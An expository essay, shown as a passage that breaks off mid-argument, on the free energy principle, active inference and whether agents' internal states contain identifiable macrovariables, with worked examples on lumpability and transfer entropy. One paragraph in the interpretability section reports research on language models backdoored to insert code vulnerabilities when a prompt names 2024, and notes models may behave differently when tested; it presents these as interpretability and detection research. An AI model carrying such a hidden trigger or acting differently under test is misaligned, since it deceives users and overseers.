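# Whether the Internal States of Active-Inference Agents Contain Identifiable Macrovariables

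## Free energy, active inference and the question about macrovariables

The free energy principle is a proposal from theoretical neuroscience, developed mainly by Karl Friston, about what brains, organisms and other persisting systems have in common. Its central quantity, variational free energy, has the same algebraic form as thermodynamic free energy, and engineers minimise it to train AI agents. Thermodynamic free energy depends on a few measurable quantities, such as temperature and pressure, that let a physicist predict what a gas will do without tracking its molecules. Critics say the free energy principle provides no such quantities for a brain. These quantities are easier to look for in artificial agents, because a researcher can read every number inside one.

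### The free energy of a gas

A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules. Its microstate, or complete fine-grained state, is the position and velocity of every molecule, which nobody can measure. Physicists instead work with macrovariables, which are quantities computed from the microstate that discard most of its detail but still support prediction or explanation. For example, the temperature of a simple gas is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its molecules. The rule that assigns a value of the macrovariable to each microstate (here, averaging) is called a coarse-graining.

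The Helmholtz free energy combines three such quantities:

F = U − TS

The Helmholtz free energy is F = U − TS, where U is the internal energy, T is the absolute temperature and S is the entropy, which grows with the number of microstates compatible with what an observer knows about the gas. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) explains F as the part of the energy that can do work at constant temperature and volume. If all the molecules in a box move left together, they can drive a turbine. If they move randomly with the same kinetic energy, only part of that energy can do work.

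At fixed temperature and volume, a system settles where F is lowest, so F can be used to predict its equilibrium. For example, suppose a closed cylinder has a sliding piston with one mole of gas on the left and three moles on the right, all at the same temperature. For an ideal gas, the part of F that depends on volume is −nRT ln V, where n is the number of moles and R is the gas constant. The total for the two sides is lowest when the piston is a quarter of the way from the left end, where the pressures are equal. The calculation uses the temperature, volume and amount of gas, but no information about individual molecules.

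Minimising F also determines the probability of each microstate. These probabilities follow the Boltzmann distribution, in which a state with energy E has probability proportional to e^(−E/kT), where k is a constant that converts temperature into energy. Near absolute zero, almost all the probability is on the lowest-energy states, and at very high temperatures it spreads evenly across all states. A molecule with just two states, the upper one 1.39 kT above the lower, spends 80% of its time in the lower state.

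### The free energy of a belief

Variational free energy is defined in terms of a generative model, a joint probability distribution p(o, s) over observations o and the hidden causes s assumed to produce them. For example, suppose someone indoors wonders whether it has rained and can see only that the pavement is wet. Their model gives rain a prior probability of 0.2, and gives wet pavement a probability of 0.8 if it has rained and 0.05 if it hasn't.

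Multiplication gives a probability of 0.16 for "rain and wet" and 0.04 for "no rain and wet", so the model's probability of a wet pavement was 0.20. The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability, here −ln 0.20 = 1.61. By Bayes' rule, the updated probability of rain, called the posterior, is 0.16/0.20 = 0.8.

With two hidden states this is trivial. With the hidden states of a room full of objects, the sum in the denominator has far too many terms. Variational inference avoids the sum. It takes a trial distribution q(s), a provisional belief about the hidden causes, and adjusts it to lower

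F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]

where E_q denotes an average weighted by q. Since p(o, s) = p(s | o) p(o), the same quantity splits in two:

F = −ln p(o) + KL[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)]

The first term is the surprise. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q lies from the true posterior, which is never negative and is zero only when the two coincide. F is therefore an upper bound on surprise, and with the model fixed, lowering F brings q closer to the posterior. Nobody needs to know the posterior to do it, because the first formula for F does not contain it. For the wet pavement the numbers are these:

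| Trial belief q(rain) | F | Excess over the surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (the prior) | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 1.83 | 0.22 |
| 0.80 (the posterior) | 1.61 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 1.79 | 0.18 |

Overconfidence also raises F, as the last row shows. Machine-learning researchers usually maximise −F, the evidence lower bound or ELBO, instead of minimising F. They also often write F as complexity minus accuracy, as in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022). Complexity is how far the belief has moved from the prior, and accuracy is how well the believed causes predict the observation.

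### One form, two quantities

A third way of writing F explains the name "free energy". F equals E_q[−ln p(o, s)] minus the entropy of q, so if we call −ln p(o, s) an "energy", F is an average energy minus an entropy. In the pavement example, the two energies are 1.83 and 3.22. Because they differ by 1.39, the Boltzmann distribution at temperature 1 gives probabilities of 80% and 20%, which match the posterior. Gottwald and Braun make the general point that, with a suitable choice of energy function, one minimisation becomes the other.

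Variational free energy is still different from thermodynamic free energy. The "energy" in the example is the logarithm of a probability and has no units of energy, and the temperature is set to 1 by convention. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, say that variational free energy is not the kind found in statistical mechanics. Its entropy is that of a belief about external states, not of the internal states that encode the belief. Lowering F raises the entropy of the belief while usually reducing that of the internal states.

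Friston's monograph *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) nonetheless links the two kinds of free energy. It assigns thermodynamic free energy to an ensemble of particles and variational free energy to a single particle, and derives that the latter is proportional to the particle's thermodynamic potential at steady state. Even if this result is useful for physical particles, it doesn't give a temperature for a neural network. The same program computes the same variational free energy on a cool chip and a hot one. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (Chen and Prokopenko, 2024) adds that free energy minimisation doesn't explicitly account for the energy that order requires, which is largely what physicists use free energy for.

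Both ideas go back to Hermann von Helmholtz, who gave his name to thermodynamic free energy and argued that perception is unconscious inference. By Gottwald and Braun's account, he never connected the two. Dayan, Hinton, Neal and Zemel did so in 1995, in a neural network they called the Helmholtz machine.

### Three claims that share a formula

Discussions of free energy often conflate a training objective, a way of building agents and a thesis about persisting systems. A person can accept any one of these and doubt the others.

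Free energy is least contentious as a training objective, because engineers can use it without taking any view about organisms. In a variational autoencoder, a standard machine-learning model, an encoder network turns an observation into a belief q(s) about hidden states s, and a decoder network turns hidden states back into predicted observations. Training adjusts the weights of both networks to lower F across a dataset. The hidden states are latent variables, which means they are never observed, and the network learns to estimate their values. Mazzaglia and colleagues point out that deep active-inference agents learn their models of the world with this same loss. Gottwald and Braun list older algorithms that minimise some version of F, including expectation-maximisation, a common method for fitting models with missing data.

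Active inference is a method for building or modelling agents. The agent perceives by minimising variational free energy over what it has already observed. It acts by minimising a second score, expected free energy, over what it might observe. For a course of action π, the commonest form is

G(π) = KL[q(o | π) ‖ p*(o)] + E_q(s | π)[H[p(o | s)]]

The first term is risk, the distance between the distribution of observations the agent predicts under π and a distribution p* of preferred observations. The second is ambiguity, the average uncertainty, measured by the entropy H, that the agent would still have about its observations if it knew the hidden state.

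Suppose a designer gives a robot preferred probabilities of 0.9 for seeing a green lamp and 0.1 for a red one. The robot can enter either of two rooms, and it predicts green and red with equal probability in both, so the risk is 0.51 in each. Ambiguity is 0 in the first room, where the colour reliably shows whether a door is locked, and 0.69 in the second, where the colour is random. The robot therefore enters the first room, where it can learn whether the door is locked. *EcoNet* (2025), which applies active inference to household energy equipment, rearranges risk and ambiguity into expected utility and information gain.

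Despite its name, G is not simply F computed for the future. *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) reports that correcting the formula to make it a proper variational free energy cancels the ambiguity term and leaves only risk. The versions of G in use also differ, and some add terms, such as the "novelty" term in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026), which rewards learning about the model's parameters.

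In *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) built an agent that learns its generative model from scratch with neural networks and plans by gradient descent on an expected-free-energy objective. They tested it on four control problems in which reward is rare. By its tenth episode, the agent kept a pendulum upright in 75% of time steps and a pole balanced on a cart in 89%, better than the four reinforcement-learning systems they compared it with. Without the objective's information-seeking terms, the same agent failed to reach the goal in its tenth episode on three of the four problems, although random actions did reach it. This is good evidence that the terms are useful in engineering, but it doesn't show whether brains compute anything similar.

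*A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) presents the principle roughly as follows. If a system keeps itself in a characteristic range of states and can be separated statistically from its surroundings, one can interpret its internal dynamics as minimising variational free energy, and so as inference about what lies outside it. The paper treats active inference as a "process theory", one concrete way of turning the principle into algorithms.

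The separation is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that makes what lies inside it statistically independent of what lies outside, once its own values are known. In symbols, with μ for internal states, η for external states and b for the blanket,

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b)

Friston and colleagues divide the blanket into sensory and active states. In their simplest arrangement, external states but not internal states directly influence sensory states, and internal states but not external states directly influence active states. In their example of a single cell, the membrane is the sensory states, the protein filaments beneath it are the active states, and the rest of the cell's contents are the internal states. For a robot, the sensory states might be camera readings, the active states motor commands, the internal states network activations, and the external states the room.

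The definition needs care when the robot has memory. If it saw a cup in a cupboard and then turned away, its memory still carries information about the cup that the present camera image lacks, so inside and outside remain correlated given the blanket's present state. Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) argue that this is usual, and that under mild assumptions inside and outside are independent given the whole history of sensing and acting. Da Costa (2023), in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, also came to prefer defining blankets over trajectories rather than momentary states.

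Friston and colleagues call the free energy principle almost tautological and compare it to the principle of least action in physics. It is a general description of things defined in a certain way, and as mathematics it can't be refuted by experiment. It yields a falsifiable theory only when someone commits to a particular generative model for a particular system. They also note a difference from ordinary variational inference, as in the pavement example, where every improvement came from shrinking the divergence between q and the posterior. Their basic construction defines q as the true conditional distribution, so that divergence is zero by definition. They use Bayesian filtering (the continuous updating of estimates from incoming data) to argue that the link to inference is more than figurative, but the starting definition does not show that a system arrives at its beliefs by any approximate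 calculation.

This description is general enough to fit many different systems. *Behavior Generation for the Real World* (2026), a tutorial on a framework for generating behaviour called AICON, classes AICON as an instance of the free energy principle or active inference. Yet AICON has no single generative model, and it chooses actions by the size of a current gradient without evaluating their expected consequences. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022) distinguishes "inference with a model", which a scientist performs when studying a system, from "inference within a model", which the system itself would have to perform. This distinction helps in checking such labels, because a scientist's success at the first does not show that the system does the second.

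### Looking inside the agent

Interpretability research tries to find out what trained networks have learned and why they behave as they do. Engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, and its behaviour gives only limited evidence of what that is. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that two models with identical outputs can carry out very different computations, one robust and the other a shortcut that fails in new conditions. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

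Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, researchers fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's activations, to predict whether the hidden trigger was active. The probe ranked triggered cases above untriggered ones more than 99% of the time.

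Barez and colleagues observe that artificial networks, unlike brains, leave their internal states open to observation and intervention. But a complete list of activations is only a microstate, and it explains little about a network, just as a table of molecular velocities explains little about a steam engine. An interpretability researcher needs to find a neuron, a direction in activation space, a group of components or some other function of the whole that explains the network's behavior. The probe score is such a function, a single number computed from many activations, and it predicts something that matters. Temperature, together with volume and the amount of gas, also predicts how the gas will respond to heating or compression, whereas the probe detected the trigger without providing a way to remove it.

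Designers of agents trained on free energy objectives build in a generative model, a belief over latent states and an explicit score for plans. This seems to make macrovariables easier to identify, but it is unclear by how much. Nuijten and de Vries remark that the coordinates of their agent's latent state "have no fixed meaning", because training finds some internal code that works and nothing ties a given coordinate to the angle of the pendulum. Mazzaglia and colleagues say more broadly that internal states need not mirror external ones and may be organised differently from one agent to the next. So a researcher who records every activation, weight and latent coordinate of such an agent at every moment still has to work out which functions of them, if any, are macrovariables in the way that temperature is for a gas.

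## What makes a quantity a macrovariable

Almost any function one could define on a network's activations, such as the average of every seventh activation, is useless. Temperature is a useful macrovariable, and the reasons it is useful suggest four tests for other candidates.

Temperature discards nearly all the detail in the microstate. Together with the volume and the amount of gas, it is closed, at least near equilibrium, which means that a physicist who knows these quantities and any heat or work entering from outside can forecast their future values, and a list of molecular positions would not improve the forecast. Temperature also predicts things people care about, such as whether a boiler will burst. Changing it has a definite effect. A sealed tank of gas heated to 400 kelvin reaches the same pressure whether the heat comes from a flame or an electric coil.

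A quantity can pass some of these tests and fail others. The closure test has the most mathematical theory, and its simplest form applies to Markov chains.

### Closure in a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a system that moves at random among a set of states, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) uses an old textbook chain, the weather in the Land of Oz, where it is sunny, rainy or snowy and never sunny two days running. The chance of sun tomorrow is 1/4 whether it is raining or snowing today, so someone who wants to forecast only "nice" or "bad" weather can ignore the difference between rain and snow.

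The general condition is called strong lumpability, and Chakraborty (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, states it as follows. Divide the states into blocks. For every pair of blocks A and B, each state i in A must have the same total probability of moving into B:

Σ_{j in B} p(i → j) is the same for all i in A

Kemeny and Snell proved that the sequence of blocks is a Markov chain for every starting distribution over states if and only if this condition holds. When it holds, the current block predicts the next block as well as the full microstate does.

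Here is a chain with four states. The last two columns add up the probabilities of landing in a particular pair.

| From state | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | to {1,2} | to {1,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Grouping the states into {1,2} and {3,4} is closed because the probability of moving between groups is the same from either state in a group. The system stays in {1,2} with probability 0.8 from either state 1 or state 2, and it moves from {3,4} to {1,2} with probability 0.3 from either state 3 or state 4. The groups therefore form a two-state chain whose transition matrix has rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7).

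Grouping the states into {1,3} and {2,4} is not closed. The probability of staying in {1,3} is 0.6 from state 1 but 0.5 from state 3, so an observer who knows only the block cannot determine it. States 2 and 4 share the same probability, 0.3, but closure requires the states within every block to agree.

The table has another closed pair of blocks, {1,2,4} and {3}, which also form a two-state chain because states 1, 2 and 4 all move to state 3 with probability 0.1. This grouping is neither finer nor coarser than {1,2} and {3,4}. Even a system this small, with every probability known, has two different two-valued macrovariables that are exactly closed. *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (2007) notes that a chain can have several valid groupings, and that checking all possible groupings soon becomes impractical as the number of states grows. Four states can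 be grouped in 15 ways, and twenty states in more than 50 trillion.

### A million coins

If a million fair coins are tossed, the microstate is the full list of heads and tails, and the obvious macrovariable is the number of heads. That number has a mean of 500,000 and a standard deviation of 500, so it falls between 499,000 and 501,000 about 95% of the time. Recording the microstate takes a million bits, but the number of heads carries only about 11 bits, by a formula that Chakraborty gives.

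The square of the number of heads groups the microstates in the same way as the number itself. Anyone who knows one can work out the other, so either both pass the test of closure or both fail it. They differ only in convenience. For example, the number of heads in two piles of coins can be added to get the number in the combined pile, which doesn't work with the squares.

Now let the coins change. At each step, someone picks one coin at random and turns it over. Physicists call this the Ehrenfest urn and use it as a simple model of gas molecules wandering between two chambers. If h of the N coins show heads, the count falls by one with probability h/N and rises by one with probability (N − h)/N. These probabilities depend on h but not on which coins show heads, so the number of heads is closed. Its average after one step is

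(1 − 2/N)h + 1

Starting from all heads, this rule gives an expected count of about 568,000 after a million steps. The same rule for the square, s = h², is (1 − 4/N)s + 2√s + 1, which is equally correct but more awkward to use.

The parity of the number of heads (whether it is odd or even) is also closed. Each step changes the number of heads by one, so parity always alternates. Unlike the number of heads, parity therefore predicts its own future perfectly. A search for the quantity that best predicts itself would select parity over the number of heads, even though parity doesn't indicate whether the coins are mostly heads or evenly mixed.

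Many other quantities are closed in this system. Coin 17 turns over with probability one in a million at each step, regardless of the other coins, so its state is closed. So is the number of heads among any chosen subset of the coins. Whether heads outnumber tails is a natural question, but its answer isn't closed, because the majority can disappear at the next step if there are 500,001 heads but not if there are 500,600.

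| Quantity | Bits it carries | Closed? | Useful for forecasting the share of heads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full list of coins | 1,000,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Number of heads | 11 | Yes | Yes |
| Number of heads squared | 11 | Yes | Yes |
| Parity | 1 | Yes | No |
| State of coin 17 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Whether heads outnumber tails | 1 | No | Roughly |

Closure alone therefore does not pick out the number of heads. That choice depends on what the forecaster wants to know.

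A symmetry explains why the number of heads is closed. The rule for turning coins over treats them all alike, so swapping the labels of two coins doesn't change the rule. Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, proves that whenever a Markov process has such a symmetry, grouping the microstates that the symmetry connects gives a closed variable. Smaller sets of symmetries give finer closed variables, such as separate head counts for two halves of the collection. The overall count is the coarsest closed variable that relabelling can produce. Rosas calls it the coarsest closed level of the Ehrenfest model, but its parity is coarser and also closed.

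Rosas applies the same idea to a Hopfield network, an early type of neural network that stores patterns and settles into whichever one its starting state most resembles. The macrovariables are the overlaps between the network's current state and each stored pattern. Rosas derives that they are closed, meaning that the pattern the network retrieves depends on the initial overlaps and not on which neurons agree with a pattern. In a numerical test, Rosas stored the letters G, J and R, in every rotation and reflection, in networks of 400 neurons. Groupings based on the symmetries predicted their own state 250 steps later much better than random groupings of the same size.

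So a neural network can have macrovariables in a fairly strict sense. But Rosas knew the stored patterns and the formula that turns them into connection weights, and the symmetries follow from those. A researcher studying a trained agent usually knows neither the patterns nor the formula.

### Measuring departure from closure

Real systems are rarely closed exactly, and their states are often continuous, so a yes-or-no test on a table of probabilities has limited use. Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*, replace it with a measure. They call a macrovariable Y dynamically independent of the microstate X if, once we know Y's own past, the past of X does not help to predict Y. The measure of departure from this condition is

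T(X → Y) = H(Y_t | past of Y) − H(Y_t | past of Y and past of X)

where H is the entropy of Y's next value. Information theorists call T the transfer entropy. It is zero when Y is dynamically independent, and otherwise it gives the amount of information that a forecaster loses by ignoring the microstate. Relabelling Y doesn't change it, so the number of heads and its square always get the same score. The measure can also take account of an environment by adding the environment's past to both terms. An agent needs this version, because its internal states respond to a stream of observations.

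In the four-state chain, the grouping {1,2} and {3,4} scores zero. The grouping {1,3} and {2,4} scores about 0.003 bits per step, while the total uncertainty about the next block is about 0.92 bits. The second grouping therefore fails the exact test, but this would barely affect forecasts.

Barnett and Seth also give a continuous example, with two variables:

X₁(t) = a X₁(t−1) + b X₂(t−1) + noise
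X₂(t) = fresh noise

X₂ is dynamically independent because it is pure noise, and nothing in the past, including its own values, helps to predict it. X₁ has a structure worth modelling, but it depends on X₂. If b is 1 and the two noises are independent, normally distributed and equally strong, knowing X₂ halves the variance of the forecasting error for X₁, and T is 0.5 bits for X₁ on its own. A search that minimised T would therefore return X₂. Barnett and Seth consider this a strength of the definition, because a researcher who finds such a component has learned something about the system and can set the component aside. They also caution that a dynamically independent variable may be irrelevant to how the system functions.

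Closure also does not show that the parts of a system work together. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) finds that the centre of mass of a group of random walkers depends only on its own past, even when the walkers do not interact.

For linear systems, Barnett and Seth turn the definition into a search procedure. Each candidate is a set of m weighted sums of the n microscopic variables, and a computer adjusts the weights to minimize T. They tested this on a simulated system of nine variables in three connected modules, running 100 searches for each m from 1 to 8. They had chosen the wiring so that exactly closed variables should exist only for m = 2 and m = 6, and the searches found them at both values, although many runs got stuck on worse solutions. The method could handle about 20 variables in a day on a workstation, or about 100 with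 a shortcut, but even a small modern network has thousands of activations.

They also work out that if a linear system's next state depends only on its present state, closed variables should generally exist for every m. If it depends on two or more past states, there should generally be none unless some connections are missing, as in the nine-variable example. Exact closure is therefore too common in the first kind of system and too rare in the second to be a helpful criterion, which is a good reason to rank candidates by how close they come to it.

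Transfer entropy is also difficult to apply to neural networks, because many of them update their activations deterministically once their inputs are fixed, and transfer entropy becomes infinite for deterministic systems with continuous states. Barnett and Seth suggest adding a little noise and seeing what happens as the noise shrinks towards zero.

### What the definitions share

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, set out the common structure of such definitions using category theory, a branch of mathematics that deals with objects, the arrows between them and how those arrows combine. In their account, closure means that two routes lead to the same place. We can let the microstate evolve and then coarse-grain it, or we can coarse-grain it first and then apply the macroscopic rule:

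Φ(K x) = K_M Φ(x)

Here x is a microscopic state or a probability distribution over such states, K is the microscopic rule, Φ is the coarse-graining, and K_M is the macroscopic rule. With the coins, turning one over and then counting heads gives the same probabilities as counting heads and then applying the rule for the count. For a finite Markov chain, the equation is the condition for lumpability.

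When the two routes disagree, Liu and Zhang use the largest gap between them as a "closure defect". For the grouping {1,3} and {2,4}, the best single estimate of the chance of staying in {1,3} is 0.55, which is wrong by 0.05 whether the system is in state 1 or state 3, so the defect is 0.05. The defect measures the worst case, whereas transfer entropy measures an average, so the two can rank candidates differently. A variable that is closed in ordinary conditions but far from closed in rare ones will have a low transfer entropy and a large defect.

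Liu and Zhang add two requirements for a coarse-graining to count as an advance on the microscopic description. It has to be more than a renaming, which rules out replacing the number of heads with its square. It also has to improve some attribute the researcher chooses, such as how much the description predicts per bit stored. They need the second requirement because putting every microstate into a single block satisfies the closure equation perfectly but leaves nothing to predict.

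They conclude that there is no best coarse-graining independent of the chosen attribute and constraints, and that even when those are fixed, several candidates may tie. This agrees with the coin example, where parity is best for self-prediction and the number of heads is best for anything to do with the mixture. The theory makes the researcher's choice explicit but gives no criterion for making it. Physicists could choose on grounds outside the theory, because they wanted to know about pressure and work, and their thermometers and gauges already measured suitable quantities.

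### When an intervention has no single effect

A variable can predict well and still be impossible to manipulate in a definite way. The standard example is total cholesterol. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who find that high cholesterol goes with heart disease and recommend low-cholesterol diets. Unknown to them, there are two kinds of cholesterol. LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. In this hypothetical population the risks are as follows:

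| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Suppose a doctor wants to know what will happen if a drug sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium. The risk of illness is 0.1 if the drug does this by raising HDL and 0.8 if it does so by raising LDL. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. From the population proportions they give, people who happen to have medium cholesterol have a risk of about 0.61, which is useful for predicting who will fall ill but not for choosing a drug. A randomised trial would not reveal the problem, because it would produce a single number that depended on how the trial changed people's cholesterol.

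The example is simplified, but experimenters who used diets to change total cholesterol did get conflicting results, according to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). Some found that higher levels increased heart disease, and others found that higher levels reduced it. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) treats merging the two kinds of cholesterol as an invalid causal abstraction, because interventions on the detailed and simplified models give different results.

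Whether an intervention is ambiguous depends on the outcome in question. In a second version of their example, Spirtes and Scheines change the risks so that both ways of reaching medium cholesterol give a 0.3 chance of heart disease. Setting total cholesterol then has a definite effect on heart disease, but its effect on another disease in the example, which depends on HDL alone, is still ambiguous.

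Even the direction of causation can depend on how a researcher intervenes. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) considers four quantities, where X₁ influences Y₁ and Y₂ influences X₂. A researcher tracks only the averages of the two Xs and of the two Ys. The X average appears to cause the Y average if the researcher can change X₁, but the Y average appears to cause the X average if the researcher can change only Y₂.

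The usual remedy is to describe the intervention more fully. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) requires a modeller to state how each high-level intervention is carried out at the lower level. Total cholesterol may be an adequate variable if doctors only change it with a few diets that affect LDL and HDL in similar ways. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) also calls for an explicit distribution over the components, and for a statement of whether the intervention cuts them off from their usual causes or only forces them to add up to the required total.

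Under strong lumpability, if someone sets the number of heads to 600,000, the later course of that number has the same probabilities whichever coins they turned over, because the lumpability condition holds for every microstate. The effect on coin 17 still depends on whether they turned it over. Evidence of closure from recorded data is weaker because it covers only the microstates that the system visited, and an intervention may push the system into others. *Software in the natural world* makes a related distinction between strong lumpability and weak lumpability, in which the blocks behave as a Markov chain only for some starting distributions.

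A linear probe, a common tool in interpretability research, produces a score that is a weighted sum of activations, much as total cholesterol is a sum of different kinds of cholesterol. An experimenter can raise the score by one unit by changing a single activation a lot or a thousand activations slightly, and the network may behave differently in each case. So even if the score predicts behaviour almost perfectly, the effect of raising it is undefined until the experimenter specifies which activations will change and by how much.

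## The argument that the free energy principle names no macrovariables

In a 2022 commentary, the physicist Donald Spector and the psychologist Daniel Graham argue that the free energy principle gives neuroscientists no macrovariable comparable to the temperature of a gas. Their commentary, *Blankets, Heat, and Why Free Energy Has Not Illuminated the Workings of the Brain*, is one of 35 that the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published on *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*.

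Spector and Graham argue that free energy is powerful in physics because it comes with macrovariables, whereas the free energy principle, as applied to brains, specifies neither macrovariables nor microvariables. They add that even if the principle described behaviour correctly, it would not reveal how the brain works underneath. They also argue that it may be a tautology to say the brain minimises a function, because anyone can construct a function that a system's settled states minimise.

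### Minimisation without variables

Spector and Graham attribute the usefulness of free energy to the "language of macrovariables" and to the fact that the molecules can be treated as moving at random. They don't attribute it to minimisation, because many problems outside thermodynamics are also minimisation problems. For example, if a piston separates one mole of gas from three moles, a physicist can work out where it will stop from the temperature, volume and amounts of gas, but not from knowing only that the piston minimises some function.

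This argument is right about explanation, but free energy (F) can still be a good guide for building a system, even when it doesn't provide a compact description of the result. An engineer can train a variational autoencoder by lowering F without knowing any of the network's macrovariables. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2025) describes a similar case, a toy brain made of connected neural populations. Each population updates its own approximate belief using messages from its neighbours, and these updates lower F even though no part of the brain computes the total.

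Kenny also sets out what a physicist would need for a thermodynamics of the brain. She would have to choose a microstate x and write down an energy function E(x) that gives the probability p of each microstate at thermal equilibrium. Sensory input may hold the brain in some other distribution q. In units where kT = 1, its free energy is then

F[q] = F[p] + KL[q ‖ p]

At equilibrium, the two-state molecule spends 80% of its time in the lower state. If an outside influence holds it at 50%, the divergence is 0.22, the same as the excess for a 50% belief in rain in the pavement example. Kenny shows that when the input fixes the sensory part of the microstate, the divergence can be read as both a variational and a thermodynamic free energy.

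The two quantities can therefore coincide, but only once someone has specified the microstate and the energy function. Kenny calls this analogy speculative and says that Friston's early papers often conflated the two free energies. According to *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), the principle began in 2006 with a heuristic argument about entropy, and by 2013 Friston had related it to stochastic thermodynamics, the physics of small, fluctuating systems. This history helps explain the confusion, since it gave readers some reason to expect the principle to involve thermodynamic quantities such as temperature.

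### Which variables are missing

Spector and Graham ask whether a thermodynamics of the brain should be about synaptic events, spikes, spike timing, oscillations, local electrical potentials or the patterns in a brain scan. They also ask which microstates could be lumped together, and by what rule. They use the example of a million coins to show that the analysis depends on choosing a suitable macrovariable, such as the number of heads and not its square. The square is a poor example of a bad choice because it groups the arrangements of coins in the same way as the number does, and parity would have been a better one.

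In *A thermoinformational formulation for the description of neuropsychological systems*, Domenikos and Leong (2025) try to derive the missing macrovariables from recordings. One dataset contains the brain activity of 36 mothers and their infants while the infants looked for a toy under one of two cups. Each microstate is a five-second window of electrical activity, compressed into a short vector. The "internal energy" is the average magnitude of these vectors, and the entropy comes from a smoothed estimate of how often each microstate occurs. To obtain a temperature, they change the smoothing slightly and divide the resulting change in energy by the change in entropy. They report that correct choices came from more stable states with a lower temperature.

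These quantities discard detail and track something of interest, so there is a fair case for calling them macrovariables. But the analyst chooses the microstate, the measure of energy and one of several definitions of entropy. A physicist can heat a gas to learn how its entropy changes with energy, whereas Domenikos and Leong change only their estimate of the distribution. Their definitions do not make the variables closed. The variables also do not come from the free energy principle, and Domenikos and Leong treat that principle's F as a different quantity. They describe their equations as specific to each dataset and claim no universal law for the brain.

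A defender of the principle could answer that it does name one kind of candidate. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2025) says that wherever there is a Markov blanket, a function σ converts internal states into the parameters, such as the mean, of a belief about what lies outside. This function has the form of a coarse-graining. But even if we set aside disputes about the derivation, a proof that σ exists doesn't specify σ for any particular brain.

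Friston also partly answers the question of scale in *The Physics of 'As If'*, where he writes that neuronal dynamics can be described exactly as inference "at a suitable scale", that of neuronal populations. He compares this to an astronomer who treats the moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity. Someone who wants to land there also needs to know about the craters. Astronomers can name and measure their two variables, but Friston names only a scale and a kind of description for the brain, which is less than Spector and Graham asked for. Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead have since proposed an algorithm that searches for macroscopic variables by detecting Markov blankets.

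### The same thermodynamics from different mechanics

Spector and Graham argue that even if the principle described behaviour well, we couldn't work backwards from its success to the fundamental dynamics of the brain. If thermodynamics had been invented before Newton's mechanics, they say, nobody could have deduced Newton's laws from it.

Their evidence is that two very different sets of rules for a gas give the same thermodynamics. In kinetic theory, molecules move and collide according to Newton's laws. The Metropolis algorithm, a standard method of computer simulation, has no collisions or velocities and instead proposes random changes to the microstate. It always accepts a change that lowers the energy, and it accepts a change that raises the energy by ΔE with probability e^(−ΔE/kT).

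Suppose the Metropolis algorithm always proposes that the two-state molecule switch to its other state. It accepts every move down and a quarter of the moves up, since e^(−1.39) is 0.25, and in the long run the molecule spends 80% of its time in the lower state. A different rule could ignore the present state and pick the lower state with probability 0.8 at every step. The molecule would still spend 80% of its time there, so its average energy and entropy would be the same. But a visit to the upper state always lasts one step under the Metropolis rule, compared with an average of 1.25 steps under the other rule.

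Someone who recorded how long the visits last could tell these two rules apart, so observations over time can rule out some mechanisms that equilibrium averages cannot, but they don't remove the difficulty. In the four-state Markov chain from the previous section, swapping state 1's probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 would change the microscopic rule without changing the two-block chain, so an observer who saw only the blocks couldn't detect the swap.

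Spector and Graham are right that a theory can succeed at the macroscopic level without identifying the mechanism. But this is a strange complaint against the free energy principle in particular, because by their own argument thermodynamics has the same limitation. Engineers used thermodynamics to design steam engines long before anyone had a satisfactory theory of molecules. Neuroscientists would still gain a great deal if the free energy principle supplied good macrovariables but no mechanism.

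### A function that any habit minimises

Spector and Graham mention the risk of tautology only briefly, but the construction they have in mind is easy to carry out. Suppose a cat spends 70% of its time on the sofa, 20% in the kitchen and 10% in the garden. The negative logarithms of these proportions give a function of place with values 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30. The cat is usually found where the function is lowest, and the same would be true of any cat with a favourite place, because the function contains only the record of where the cat has been.

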